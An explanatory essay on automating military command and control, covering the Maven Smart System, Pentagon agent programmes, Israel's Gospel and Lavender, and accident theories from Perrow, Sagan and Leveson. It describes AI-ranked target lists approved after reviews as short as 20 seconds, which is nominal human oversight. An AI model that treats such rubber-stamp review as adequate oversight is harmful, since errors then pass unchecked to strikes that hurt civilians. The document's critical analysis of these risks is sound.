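# The risks of automating military command, control and communication

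## What is military command and control, and what makes it indirect?

Command and control (C2) is the authority, people, procedures and equipment by which a military commander directs forces. The US Department of Defense's dictionary defines it more narrowly, as a designated commander's exercise of authority over assigned forces to accomplish a mission. *Automation and the Future of Command and Control* (Simonetti and Tripodi, 2020) uses this narrower definition. Command, control and communication (C3) adds the links that carry reports up and orders down. Some writers also add computers and call the result C4, a term that *The Ergonomics of Command and Control* (Stanton and Baber) lists alongside C2 and C3. Nuclear forces have their own system, nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), which consists of the warning sensors, links, procedures and people through which a government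 orders or withholds the use of nuclear weapons.

Software does a growing part of this work. It merges sensor reports, draws the map a headquarters uses for planning, proposes targets and, in some air-defence systems, fires the weapon. Armed forces want it because it is fast and because their staffs cannot keep up with the volume of data. The risk is that an error in one step passes unnoticed through the later ones, so that the commander accepts it as fact or the weapon is given the wrong coordinates.

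Athans (1980), in *System Theoretic Challenges and Research Opportunities in Military C3 Systems*, used control engineering to explain how "command" differs from "control". Command resembles what engineers call open-loop control. The commander makes a plan in advance that tells subordinate commanders who is to do what, where, when and why, and generally lets them decide how. Control resembles feedback. The commander uses surveillance to estimate the situation, compares the estimate with the plan, and issues new orders to correct the difference. Errors in surveillance can therefore lead to wrong orders, just as a faulty thermometer can cause a thermostat to keep heating a hot room.

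### One report up, one order down

This example is a simplified composite because headquarters differ, but each step is ordinary. A coastal radar detects a ship, and a program at the radar site turns the echoes into a track, which is a numbered record of the ship's position, course and speed. Radar measures position well but gives little clue to identity, as Athans points out, while a direction finder, which takes bearings on radio transmissions, can hint at identity but locates the ship poorly. The direction-finding crew reports a bearing and a guess at the type of transmitter. Both reports travel by radio or satellite link to an operations centre, where a fusion program or an operator decides whether they describe one ship or two. The ship keeps moving while these steps are carried out.

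Analysts often do the next step by hand. *Defense Command and Control* (2025), an audit by the US Congress's Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes operations centres where data arrive from several systems on several displays and analysts type them into another system. This practice, nicknamed "swivel chair" analysis, exists partly because the sources have different security classifications or formats.

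The analyst's entry then appears as a symbol on the common operating picture, a shared display that merges friendly and enemy positions from many sources. A military definition reproduced in IT Law Wiki's *Common Operational Picture* lists reports, automatic updates and overlays as the display's inputs. An intelligence officer interprets the symbol and briefs the commander. By now the report has passed through two sensors, two links, a fusion program, an analyst and a briefer. Someone looking at the symbol cannot easily tell which parts were measured, which were inferred and which were typed in.

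Suppose the commander decides to strike the depot that the ship supplies. Planners look it up in the authoritative target database, the military's official record of the location and function of possible targets. They use planning software to choose the aircraft, the base and the munitions, and a legal adviser may review the plan. The order goes over another link to the air base, where a mission planner loads the coordinates and briefs the crew. After release, the weapon steers itself to those coordinates. The steps from finding a target to striking it and assessing the result are called the kill chain. In this example, nobody in the chain may have seen the depot. If the database entry is out of date, everyone after the planners can do their job correctly and still destroy the wrong building.

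### Seeing and acting at one remove

A system is indirect when many people, databases, programs and links stand between an event and the commander, or between an order and its effect. The commander sees a representation of events and acts on events only through intermediaries.

The U.S. Marine Corps' doctrine manual *Command and Control* (1996) opens with a story that has an example of each. A battalion commander watches his platoons as green symbols on a digital map, sees what looks like an ideal route up a small valley, and orders a platoon to take it. The order goes by radio through the company to the platoon's radio operator and then to the lieutenant, who is standing in front of the valley. Thorn bushes not shown on the map have made the valley impassable, and her scouts have already found a better route some 200 yards on. She must choose between a slow advance, for which headquarters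 will blame her, and disobedience. She curses the position-locating equipment, then decides that the problem is how her superiors use it.

Later in the story, a helicopter crew spots an enemy armoured column in an area that the force had mostly not covered with sensors because planners had marked it as impassable. The crew is supposed to report to an air support centre, but bad weather has interfered with the radio all day, the airfield is nearly half an hour away, and the pilot doubts that anyone along the route to the front would believe him. He lands next to a friendly vehicle and tells its captain, who happens to be an old classmate and trusts him. The story was written to teach, and it shows what the Marine Corps expected its officers to recognise. Because it is fiction, it is not evidence of how often such things happen.

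Athans uses the Battle of Midway in 1942 as a real example. Japan planned its invasion on the assumption that the American aircraft carriers were at Pearl Harbor. US codebreakers had learned of the plan, and three carriers were waiting near Midway. The Japanese found out only after the fighting had started, and Japan lost four carriers. Commanders can act on a false picture with any technology, as the Japanese did without computers. Automation changes how that picture is formed and how quickly people act on it.

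Some indirectness is also deliberate. A single command post is an easy target, so forces spread their headquarters out and then depend on links between them. Command and control systems are also meant to filter reports, because sending every report to every commander would, in Athans's view, overwhelm them and use up scarce communications.

Commanders used to deal with distance by delegating. Simonetti and Tripodi trace this approach, now known as mission command, to the Prussian general Helmuth von Moltke, who gave broad directives and expected subordinates to use their own judgement. They argue that networks encourage the opposite, because a commander who can see every unit on a screen is tempted to control each one directly. During the advance into Iraq in 2003, the whole chain of command above the 1st Marine Division could follow its movements from afar. The division kept its freedom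 of action because its superiors chose to leave it alone, whereas those above the lieutenant in the valley chose to intervene.

### Which parts can a machine do?

"Automated command" can mean anything from a program that plots radar tracks to one that launches missiles. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) provides the standard way to be more exact. It separates four functions that a designer can automate: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. In the example of the ship and the depot, the radar and the direction finder gather information. Analysis covers fusing their reports and working out what the ship is. Choosing means picking the depot and matching aircraft to it, and carrying out covers everything from transmitting the order to the weapon's final turn.

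Each function can be automated to a different degree. For the choice of action, the paper draws on a ten-level scale that Sheridan and William Verplank published in 1978. At level 1 the computer offers no help. At level 4 it suggests one option, at level 5 it carries out that option if the person approves, and at level 6 the person has a limited time to veto it before the computer acts. From level 7 the computer acts first and the person hears about it afterwards, if at all, and at level 10 the person has no part.

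Military writers mostly use a coarser scheme, which Simonetti and Tripodi take from the defence analyst Paul Scharre. With a human in the loop, the machine stops and waits for a person's approval before it continues. With a human on the loop, it runs by itself while a person watches and can intervene. With a human out of the loop, nobody can intervene. In practice, the first two differ when the operator does nothing because she is distracted, is unsure or has lost her link: a weapon with a human in the loop doesn't fire, but one with a human on the loop does.

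Commanders can control people by veto too. According to Athans, the US Pacific Fleet in 1980 used what it called command "by negation". An overall commander left submarines, aircraft and surface ships to three subordinate commanders and stepped in only to stop a decision he thought wrong or to settle a dispute over resources.

All three labels describe the decision and its execution, but not the earlier steps that shaped the decision. For example, an officer may have to approve every strike after software has searched the imagery, classified one object as a missile launcher, put it at the top of a list of forty, paired it with the nearest armed aircraft and drafted the order. The officer reads the summary and approves. By any definition, there is a human in the loop. But she has not seen the launchers that the software missed, or the images in which the same object looked like a lorry. If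 she wants to check the classification, the most readily available evidence was selected by the same software. Gathering and analysis are almost wholly automatic in this example, and so is most of the choosing.

Software of this kind is a decision-support system, which analyses data and recommends targets, priorities or plans for a person to accept or reject. The best-known example is the Maven Smart System, which US headquarters use for targeting. How well a person can judge the recommendations depends a good deal on the time available. GAO reports that a targeting team of the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps processed 55 targets a day during one operation, and that its officials think advanced AI tools could raise this to 5,000. One officer approving 5,000 targets around the clock would have about 17 seconds for each, while fifty officers sharing the work would have a little over 14 minutes.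 Both arrangements would count as having a "human in the loop", although the second allows much closer review.

Simonetti and Tripodi are fairly confident that machines will speed up every step of US Air Force colonel John Boyd's decision cycle (observe, orient, decide, act) except deciding, which will still need human experience and judgement. Yet they also fear that leaders will treat the software as an all-seeing oracle and stop consulting their staffs. If the software handles both observation and orientation, it is hard to see how a leader's judgement stays independent. But Athans pointed out in 1980 that faster weapons had already cut the time for tactical decisions, and that a computer aid can help a commander reach a better decision in the minutes available. Without such aids, an analyst is often retyping information rather than examining it carefully.

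### From SAGE to a single network

The first large system to automate much of this chain was the American Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, or SAGE. By MIT Lincoln Laboratory's account, a US weather reconnaissance plane landed in Alaska in September 1949 with air samples so radioactive that only an atomic explosion could explain them. The Soviet Union had the bomb, and the United States had no good way to track bombers across a continent. SAGE was meant to solve that problem. A 1953 memo by the MIT professors George Valley and Jay Forrester, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Computer History*, proposed a net of radars feeding digital computers. The computers were to combine the data into what IBM, which built the hardware, calls a unified image of the airspace, which was in effect a common operating picture. They also helped to guide interceptors towards the bombers. The system was called "semi-automatic"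 because operators at consoles still identified aircraft and assigned weapons.

*The Air Force Goes Digital* (Rozee, 2015) describes the final SAGE design as 24 direction centres, each with two computers and close to half a million lines of code. The Computer History Museum's *A SAGE Defense* gives a figure of 23 linked sites in the United States and Canada. By the time SAGE was fully operational in 1963, the main threat had moved from bombers to missiles, and its value against missiles was doubtful. Some sites still ran until 1982. Valley later dismissed the idea that SAGE had won acceptance on excellence alone.

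From the 1960s the United States also connected its headquarters around the world through the World Wide Military Command and Control System and its successors. Around 2000 the guiding idea became network-centric warfare, in which sensors, commanders and soldiers on one network share the same view of the battlefield. In practice, however, each service had built its own tactical network, and an Army network could not exchange data with a Navy or Air Force one, according to a Congressional Research Service briefing that USNI News republished.

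Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2) is the Pentagon's plan, launched in 2019, to connect them. Officials argued that future wars might require decisions within hours, minutes or even seconds, while the existing process took days. The Department of Defense's *Summary of the Joint All-Domain Command & Control (JADC2) Strategy* (2022) gives the aim as "information and decision advantage". Another Congressional Research Service paper, *Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2)* (2021), describes algorithms that would identify targets and then recommend the best weapon, and reports analysts' doubts about cost and technical maturity. In 2023 the plan expanded to include allies and became Combined JADC2, or CJADC2.

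Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control (CJADC2) is more a concept and a budget line than a machine. The Pentagon asked for over $1.4 billion for it in fiscal year 2025. The original slogan was to connect every sensor to every shooter, but a senior Air Force official told the Government Accountability Office (GAO) that people now largely regard this as unrealistic. GAO also found that several regional and functional commands could not explain how their own projects contributed. Still, The Watch's *Joint force, allies make progress on command and control modernization* (2026) calls CJADC2 a cornerstone. If it succeeds, data will flow between systems without an analyst retyping it. This will eliminate typing errors, but it will also remove a person who might have questioned an odd entry. By GAO's account, full control of a contested battlefield would mean linking hundreds of critical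 systems. Linking that many makes it more likely that parts will affect one another in ways nobody planned (interactive complexity) and too fast for anyone to step in (tight coupling).

GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026) describes the Army's share of this work, a new battlefield network in four layers. Radios and satellite links move the data, computers and cloud services store it, a common data layer makes it available, partly through AI services, and applications present it to soldiers. One of the network's key features, the common operating picture, is still in development. Every application is meant to draw on the same data layer, so a wrong entry there could reach all of them. The Army tentatively plans to equip 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal year 2032, but it has no detailed schedule of which units will get the network in which year.

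## How is command and control automated today, and why?

The Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir builds for the Pentagon, is the US programme closest to the single network of CJADC2. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 because American drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. Google worked on the project but pulled out in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took its place. Maven also includes AI models that recognise vehicles and other objects in imagery, but people often use the name for the Smart System alone.

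### From a detection to a strike

*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, is the most detailed public description of the system. It draws on official demonstrations, a 2026 book by the journalist Katrina Manson and unpublished Palantir documents, so a good deal of its detail comes from people who want the system to look good.

Maven first merges drone video, radar images, intercepted signals, written documents and other data into one common operating picture. In 2024 the version at US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, took in 179 sources, and people in the industry told CSIS that the number has since risen significantly.

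Computer-vision models search imagery and draw a yellow box around each possible target, and analysts review the labels. In March 2026, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, publicly demonstrated the next step. He said "Left click, right click, left click" as he moved a detection into the targeting workflow, DefenseScoop's *DOD components face 'aggressive' timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) reports.

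Commanders can also have the software list targets by type, such as radar stations, missile batteries or senior commanders, and rank them by strategic importance, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). Klare does not explain how the software measures importance. The ranking matters even though a person makes the decision, because an officer with limited time will start at the top.

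Once an officer has picked a target, another algorithm ranks the available units and weapons for striking it by time to strike, distance and fuel. Maven can also propose a direction of attack and the munitions. The officer chooses an option, can order the strike from the same screen, and then watches the result on the sensor feeds. According to Klare, the software can review the damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes.

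People approve targets at several points. An analyst confirms the label, the staff narrow the list to targets they may lawfully attack, and the request goes up the chain of command. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes this procedure at the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, which refined Maven through exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Maven narrows the choice to a few ranked options, which is about level 3 on the ten-level scale of automation. But with the same software, an officer who always accepts the top option and clicks to send the order is working at roughly level 5.

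Operators can also choose not to use the software, and some have switched algorithms off. In another case, soldiers told Probasco's team that shifting weather had made an algorithm less accurate and that they had worked with the developers to improve it. A former senior defence official told DefenseScoop that people who watched Stanley's demonstration wrongly concluded that AI was running the war with Iran. The demonstration does show how little work remains between a detection and an order. That work includes checking that the records behind a target are current, a check that apparently failed before the strike on a school in Minab, Iran.

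### Language models and agents

Language models came later than computer vision. In late 2024 Palantir began to offer Anthropic's model Claude on classified networks, and Claude became the language model inside Maven. A language model can look for patterns over time in thousands of a vision model's detections, such as a launcher at a certain position, and answer an analyst's questions in ordinary English. Sean Batir, a former technology chief for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, told Manson that the models also help analysts interpret what an enemy intends and develop courses of action. An anonymous official at the same agency told her that language models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. CSIS repeats both figures without saying how they were measured.

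The Pentagon fell out with Anthropic in 2026 after the company refused to drop its restrictions on using its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have agreed to supply models for classified networks, though CSIS found it unclear which of these models would run in Maven.

Much of what language models do in headquarters is paperwork. Vincent (2026) reports in *Tech expert 'embeds' prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* that data scientists at US Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo, built about 33 small applications in the first two weeks of the Iran war. One searched incoming State Department cables for anything that might affect the command, such as a country's restrictions on overflight. Another summarised the previous day's movements, including late ones, in about 15 seconds, a task that the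 command's AI chief said used to take four or five people hours. The Marine Corps has replaced its manual situation reports with a Maven application. These tools determine which parts of a report reach the commander, although they don't choose targets.

Agents go a step further by carrying out tasks without waiting for a question. On 25 June 2026 the Pentagon announced Agent Network, whose agents are meant to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and give commanders options "within seconds". The press release, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, rules out agents that select or strike targets on their own. (DOW stands for Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense.) MeriTalk lists operational planning and "predictive targeting" among the intended uses. The release describes most of the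 benefits, and the testing, in the future tense, so Agent Network is best treated as a project that has launched but that nobody outside the Pentagon can evaluate yet. The U.S. Army also uses a research testbed, COA-GPT, to study how soldiers and AI can plan a battle together.

Simpler agents are already spreading. The Pentagon has given all three million of its personnel a tool for building their own agents without programming. In an interview for Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (2026), a defence intelligence security official with no direct role in Agent Network was enthusiastic about such tools but said that tracking how every agent performs is a major challenge. The article adds that governing all of them will be nearly impossible.

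### How far Maven has spread

Maven reportedly had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, told a conference that it had about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September, after the Iran war had begun (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Mazol did not say how often someone must log in to count as a user.

At the same conference, Stanley said that Maven had helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. That figure matches a White House count, reported by Klare, of everything the United States struck in Iran over the period. It does not show how many of the targets Maven found, how many it only displayed, or how many of its suggestions officers rejected. CSIS writes that Maven helped strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what had been possible before. Part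 of any such increase comes from having more aircraft and missiles in the region, and the published totals do not show how much comes from the software.

On 9 March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the Pentagon to make Maven a "program of record" by the end of September. A program of record has its own line in the budget, and the armed services must organise training and maintenance for it. Feinberg's memo also moved oversight of Maven to the Pentagon's AI office and raised the possibility of placing the system permanently under a CJADC2 office, according to DefenseScoop's *Feinberg's new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as 'the cornerstone' for CJADC2* (2026). A former senior defence official told DefenseScoop that it matters whether Maven remains a way to see the situation and share intelligence or becomes a platform for command and control. The official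 called these "fundamentally different things" and suggested that, if Maven became a command and control platform, the military might do its targeting directly in the software instead of handing suggested targets to people for review.

In October the Marine Corps extended access to Maven from selected commands to the whole service, including the reserves. Marines could previously use Maven only on the military's secret-level network, but can now use it on any network they have clearance for (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*).

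Public information about military AI has not kept pace with its use. *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Pentagon spokespersons, when asked in November, declined to confirm who was running the Maven programme. By then the Pentagon's AI office had become the Super Intelligence Office, under an executive order that replaced the term "artificial intelligence" across the government. The office's website listed only two officials. A former military official told Vincent that without transparency there is a real risk of misuse.

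### What other armed forces use

NCIA's *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025), a notice from NATO's communications agency, reports that the alliance completed its purchase of a version of the Maven Smart System in March 2025. The buyer was Allied Command Operations, which runs NATO's military operations. NATO's *The Joint Warfare Centre Trains to Integrate Maven Smart System* (2025) calls it the alliance's first AI-enabled command and control system. It is installed at NATO's supreme headquarters in Belgium and at a joint command in the Netherlands, though that does not show how much those headquarters rely on it. "We are at the foothills of understanding what it can do for us," Vice Admiral Morley said in remarks that Janes published.

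Volunteers and soldiers started Ukraine's Delta system, and the defence ministry later adopted it. Delta merges reports from drones, satellites, sensors and observers into a map that units can open on a laptop or phone. It mainly automates the gathering and sharing of information, and the ministry has added AI that recognises Russian vehicles in drone video. Delta also helps units coordinate drone flights, but people still choose which targets to attack and which weapons to use. Unlike most comparable systems, it has been used daily through years of war.

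Israel has used software further along the kill chain. Its Gospel system recommends buildings and other structures as targets, and the Israeli army has acknowledged using it to produce targets quickly. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said in 2023 that the army used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza and that the new system had produced 100 in one day. Another system, Lavender, deals with people, and its use is disputed. In an investigation published in April 2024, six Israeli intelligence officers told the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew site Local Call that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war. They said staff approved names with almost no checking, even though they knew the system was wrong in about one case in ten. *The Autonomous Conductor?*, a paper from the Canadian peace research group Project Ploughshares,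 cites reports of reviews as short as 20 seconds that in practice only confirmed that the target was male.

The Israeli army denied this. It said that it does not use AI to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether someone is one, that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts must examine each target independently. In both accounts, software brought together data about individuals and people made the final decision. The accounts differ on whether the output was a list to act on or only a reference for analysts, and on how much checking people did before they approved a target. The officers spoke anonymously, and the army has not released records that would settle this. But the officers' testimony is specific, and a written rule requiring independent examination does not show that officers under pressure followed it.

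Far less is known about Russia's Svod, with little public evidence of how well it works or how widely Russian units have it. Project Ploughshares says it "appears designed" to merge data from drones, reconnaissance and battlefield reports for commanders and front-line units. One reported motive is that Russian officers were failing to make decisions in time. Kateryna Bondar, an analyst the group cites, considers Svod less centralised than some of the Western projects.

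Chinese systems are harder still to assess. The Pentagon's annual reports on China describe a concept called multi-domain precision warfare, in which networks using AI and big data would find weak points in an enemy's systems and direct strikes against them. The *South China Morning Post* reported in 2024 that researchers at a Chinese military college had built an "AI commander", but it took part only in computer war games. Neither is evidence that China has fielded an equivalent to Maven. Chinese military media do follow Maven closely. *美军以Maven系统推动智能转型* (roughly, "The US military uses Maven to drive its AI transformation"), an October 2026 article from the armed forces' newspaper on 中国军网, describes Maven as a standing part of American joint command. It also says that the system's recognition gets markedly worse under jamming, in cities and against camouflage, and that storing so much secret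 data in one place is a security risk.

### The case for automation

The first military argument for automation is that armed forces collect more data than people can review. During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, some American drones filmed around the clock and nobody reviewed the footage. In 2022 the technology chief of Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to go through a single day of its imagery. Even if that estimate is ten times too high, reviewing a day's imagery within a day would take more than 3,000 analysts, and the Pentagon collects far more than Maxar does. US officials say that Maven processes about six million pages of text a day. At two minutes a page and eight hours a day, that would take 25,000 readers. Without software, such material would often go unreviewed, so for most of it, critics are wrong to compare the software with a careful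 analyst.

People also read badly when they are tired. Stanley says this was one of the original reasons for Project Maven, because analysts watched screens for 16 hours a day and missed things. They spent much of their time on work that required no judgement. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who founded the project, says that 97 percent of the effort went into collecting the data and 3 percent into analysing it. A single system also removes much of the copying of data between systems, which Stanley says used to involve eight or nine. With everything on one map, an officer can at least see friendly troops and civilians near a target without phoning another office. The Chinese article objects that at a high tempo Maven itself can produce more output than a commander can absorb.

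Another argument for automation is speed. A mobile missile launcher can fire and drive away within minutes, so a targeting process that takes hours will often strike a place the launcher has already left. Defence against missiles allows even less time. A ship's radar 20 metres above the water cannot detect a missile flying five metres above the waves until it is about 28 kilometres away. At just under the speed of sound the missile arrives in some 90 seconds, and at twice that speed in about 45. In that time the crew must detect it, decide that it is hostile, choose a weapon and fire, perhaps against several missiles at once. They have no time to consult a distant headquarters, and the ship may be sunk if they do each step by hand.

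The staffs themselves also need protection, since a headquarters concentrated in one place is an easy target. Jensen and Strohmeyer's *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations* argues that the American staff system, which goes back 200 years to Napoleon, is too slow, and that China plans to attack US decision networks with missiles, cyberattacks and jamming. It proposes smaller staffs in which AI does much of the routine analysis. The Pentagon's AI office paid for the report and Strohmeyer works at Scale AI, a company with an interest in its conclusions, but big headquarters are indeed vulnerable. It is less clear how a small staff would cope when its network goes down. The report calls for people to be able to take over, but a staff that is small because software does most of its work will not have enough people to do that work by hand.

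The most widely repeated evidence that a small staff is enough comes from Probasco. She writes that XVIII Airborne Corps, using Maven, matched the performance of the time-critical targeting cell of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which many people regard as the most efficient in US military history. The 2003 cell, which dealt with targets that might soon move or disappear, had more than 2,000 people, while the corps's cell had about 20. CSIS calls this the most striking public measure of Maven's productivity, but it quotes her and adds no measurement of its own.

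Her study was about how the military and its suppliers managed to build Maven. Her team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, and attended one development exercise in June 2023. She gives no source for the comparison and does not say whether "performance" means the number of targets, the time per target or something else. The Field Artillery Association's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment* describes one exercise in which the corps used its search software to find training equipment in North Carolina and Nevada and passed the targets on digitally. An artillery brigade then fired live rounds and a B-52 dropped live bombs. But these were practice targets, whereas the cell of 2003 worked in a war, against people who were hiding and shooting back, with civilians nearby.

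The two headcounts may not cover the same work either. Probasco says only that the 2003 cell "benefitted from" 2,000 staff, who could include much of the surrounding operations centre. The figure of 20 counts the targeting cell and apparently leaves out the engineers who sat with the soldiers during exercises, the staff of at least 21 companies that worked on the software, and the people who kept the data feeds running. Nobody has published how much of the labour disappeared and how much moved elsewhere.

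The comparison also doesn't measure accuracy. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that human analysts at the corps identified objects correctly 84 percent of the time and Maven about 60 percent. The models have probably improved since then, and even 60 percent accuracy is useful for deciding which images a person should look at first. It is much less useful if 20 people have to process as many targets as 2,000 once did and have little time to check Maven's identifications.

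## Why do large command systems fail in ways nobody planned?

A chain of reliable steps can still produce a bad result fairly often. Suppose a report passes through 20 steps before it reaches the commander, and each step handles it correctly 99 percent of the time. The chance that it arrives without errors is 0.99 to the 20th power, or about 82 percent. With 50 steps, the chance falls to about 61 percent. These numbers are illustrative, and some real steps, such as Maven's object recognition, have been much less accurate.

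The calculation assumes that errors at different steps are independent, that any error spoils the result and that nobody corrects errors later. For 20 steps, independence is close to the worst case, because the share of reports without errors can never fall below 80 percent. If the same difficult reports cause errors at several steps, more of the other reports are error-free. Correction makes a bigger difference. If checks catch half of all errors, the figure for 50 steps rises from 61 to 78 percent. Many errors are also harmless, such as a misspelt unit name.

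A network is more complicated than a chain because each part can affect more than the next one in line. Ten connected parts form 45 possible pairs, and a hundred form 4,950 (for n parts, n(n − 1)/2). This count overstates the problem because most pairs never interact in practice, but it also leaves out combinations of three or more parts, which are far more numerous. A team of engineers can examine 45 pairs one by one, but no team can examine 4,950 under every condition that a war might bring.

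### Normal accidents

The American sociologist Charles Perrow based a theory on this difficulty after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve there stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light on the control panel showed only whether the valve was receiving power, so the operators believed it was shut and cut back the emergency cooling. The industry responded with better training, equipment and design. In *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island*, Perrow considered these improvements useful but minor.

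In *Normal Accidents* (1984), Perrow extended the argument to other technologies. He worried about systems that combine interactive complexity with tight coupling. In these systems, parts affect each other in unplanned ways that hide the fault, and people have too little time to correct it. A university is complex too, but a muddle in one department seldom stops the others, and people have weeks to sort it out. Perrow thought accidents were bound to happen eventually in systems with both properties, so he called them "normal", although they may be rare.

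Perrow classed military early warning and nuclear weapons as complex, tightly coupled systems. His theory implies that errors will be hard to recognise in a headquarters whose programs all draw on one store of data. An officer who sees the same wrong entry on the common operating picture, in the target list and in an intelligence summary might think the three confirm one another. If software has already matched a weapon to the target, she has little time to discover that they share a source.

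He also saw a dilemma in how to run such systems. Because they are complex, they need people on the spot who can use their judgement when something odd happens, but because they are tightly coupled, they also need fixed procedures and instant obedience. An organisation cannot easily have both. Armies have long argued over a version of this problem in deciding how much to leave to subordinates.

### Why backups help less than they seem to

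Engineers often deal with an unreliable part by adding a second one. If two communication channels each fail once in 100 attempts, and the failures are independent, both fail together once in 10,000. Suppose instead that a tenth of each channel's failures come from a cause that disables both, such as a power cut. That cause alone disables the pair once in 1,000 attempts. The remaining failures coincide about once in 12,000, so both channels fail together roughly once in 925 attempts, about eleven times as often as if their failures were independent. Adding a third channel with the same shared cause barely helps, because all three still fail together about once in 1,000 attempts, compared with once in a million if they were independent.

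The one-tenth share is an assumption chosen to show the effect. The real share could be close to zero for a radio link and a buried cable with separate crews and power supplies, and close to one for two displays that read the same database. The sum also leaves out how people behave when they know they have a backup. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) describes how NASA managers launched the space shuttle Challenger in cold weather partly because its booster joints had a second rubber seal. The failure of the first seal led to the failure of the second.

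A single cause can disable several parts of a system at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure. Maintenance can produce one as easily as design. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) describes an airliner that lost oil pressure in all three engines because mechanics had left the sealing rings off all three oil plugs. A safeguard can also cause an accident. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium that the builders had added for safety broke loose and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted.

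Backup sensors also involve a trade-off between missing a real event and reacting to a false one. If two sensors each give a false alarm once in 100 days and either can trigger a response, there are nearly twice as many false alarms as with one sensor. If both must agree, false alarms become rare, but one broken sensor can hide a real attack.

### Organisations that seldom fail

Some organisations run dangerous technology for decades with few disasters. Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and their colleagues called these high-reliability organisations, and studied two aircraft carriers, American air traffic control, electricity grids and firefighting teams to learn how they did it. Staff at these organisations knew the technology thoroughly, worried constantly about what might go wrong and studied small failures before they grew. They also duplicated important checks. On the carriers, at least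 three people controlled the setting of the gear that stops a landing aircraft, and the officer in charge of flight operations watched them.

These researchers thought that an organisation could escape Perrow's dilemma by training everyone in the same responses and values, then trusting people far down the hierarchy to act alone in a crisis. On an aircraft carrier, for example, even the lowest-ranking sailor could call off a landing. On this view, a large command system can be safe if junior analysts are free to stop a strike, crews rehearse failures and nobody suffers for reporting a mistake. It also follows that when such a system fails, investigators should look first at staffing, training and priorities.

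Leveson and colleagues object that the researchers chose organisations with good records and credited their habits for those records, without checking whether organisations with bad records had the same habits. They also point out that the systems studied were not tightly coupled. Air traffic controllers divide the sky into sectors and keep aircraft well apart, which leaves time to correct a mistake. The sailor's authority is safe to grant because it only allows the sailor to stop a landing, and the aircraft can then fly round and try again. Holding fire is usually a similarly safe choice in a planned strike on a building, but not for a ship with a missile less than a minute away.

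The carriers were also operating in peacetime when La Porte's group visited, so a captain could cancel flights in bad weather with few consequences. In war he might have to launch despite the weather. Dulac and colleagues looked for statistics comparing carrier accidents in peace and war and found none, so nobody knows how well the carriers' good safety record would hold up in combat.

### Sagan's test

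The political scientist Scott Sagan used the history of American nuclear weapons to compare the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). In his summary, quoted in *A Limit to Safety* (2023) from UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, high-reliability theorists think that good design and management can make operations extremely safe, while Perrow's theory holds that serious accidents in complex technology are inevitable. Nuclear weapons were a demanding test of Perrow's theory because the organisations that handled them had money, discipline and strong reasons to be careful.

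Sagan found several near-accidents unknown to outsiders, some of them false warnings of attack, and he sided more with Perrow. *Limits of safety*, a short abstract of his research, gives three reasons. Extra safety devices often hide common-mode failures, in which several devices fail in the same way. Tight coupling lets one failure spread quickly to other systems. The third reason, Sagan's main addition to Perrow, is that people learn too little from near-accidents because they have their own interests to protect. An officer who reports that his unit nearly caused a disaster may end his career, and a service that admits it may lose money or a mission.

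But none of these events led to an accidental nuclear explosion or war. Leveson and colleagues remark that the same collection can be read as a story of luck or of a well-defended system. They also cite the absence of accidental detonations as evidence against Perrow's theory, which would predict a high accident rate. UNIDIR warns against relying on that record, because a long run without disaster is weak evidence of whether one is coming. Even with a 1 percent chance of an accidental detonation every year, sixty years without one would be slightly more likely than not.

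Perrow acknowledged that he may have rated some systems as complex and tightly coupled partly because he knew they had had accidents, which would make his theory circular. Accident totals therefore cannot settle the dispute between his theory and the high-reliability view. How each near-accident ended is better evidence. A safeguard that worked as designed supports the high-reliability view, but if an accident was avoided because one person happened to doubt the display, the organisation had less control than its record suggests. Sagan thought that individual good sense had played a large part in preventing accidents.

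### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, thinks both sides mistakenly treated accidents as the result of parts or people failing, and so argued mostly about whether backups work. She separates reliability, the probability that a part does what its specification requires, from safety, which is freedom from unacceptable losses, and a system can have either without the other.

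Her standard example is NASA's Mars Polar Lander. When its legs unfolded during the descent, they produced a brief false signal, which was normal for that design. The software treated the signal as proof of landing, so it shut down the engines and the craft fell to the surface. The legs and the software both met their specifications. A second computer running the same software would also have shut down the engines.

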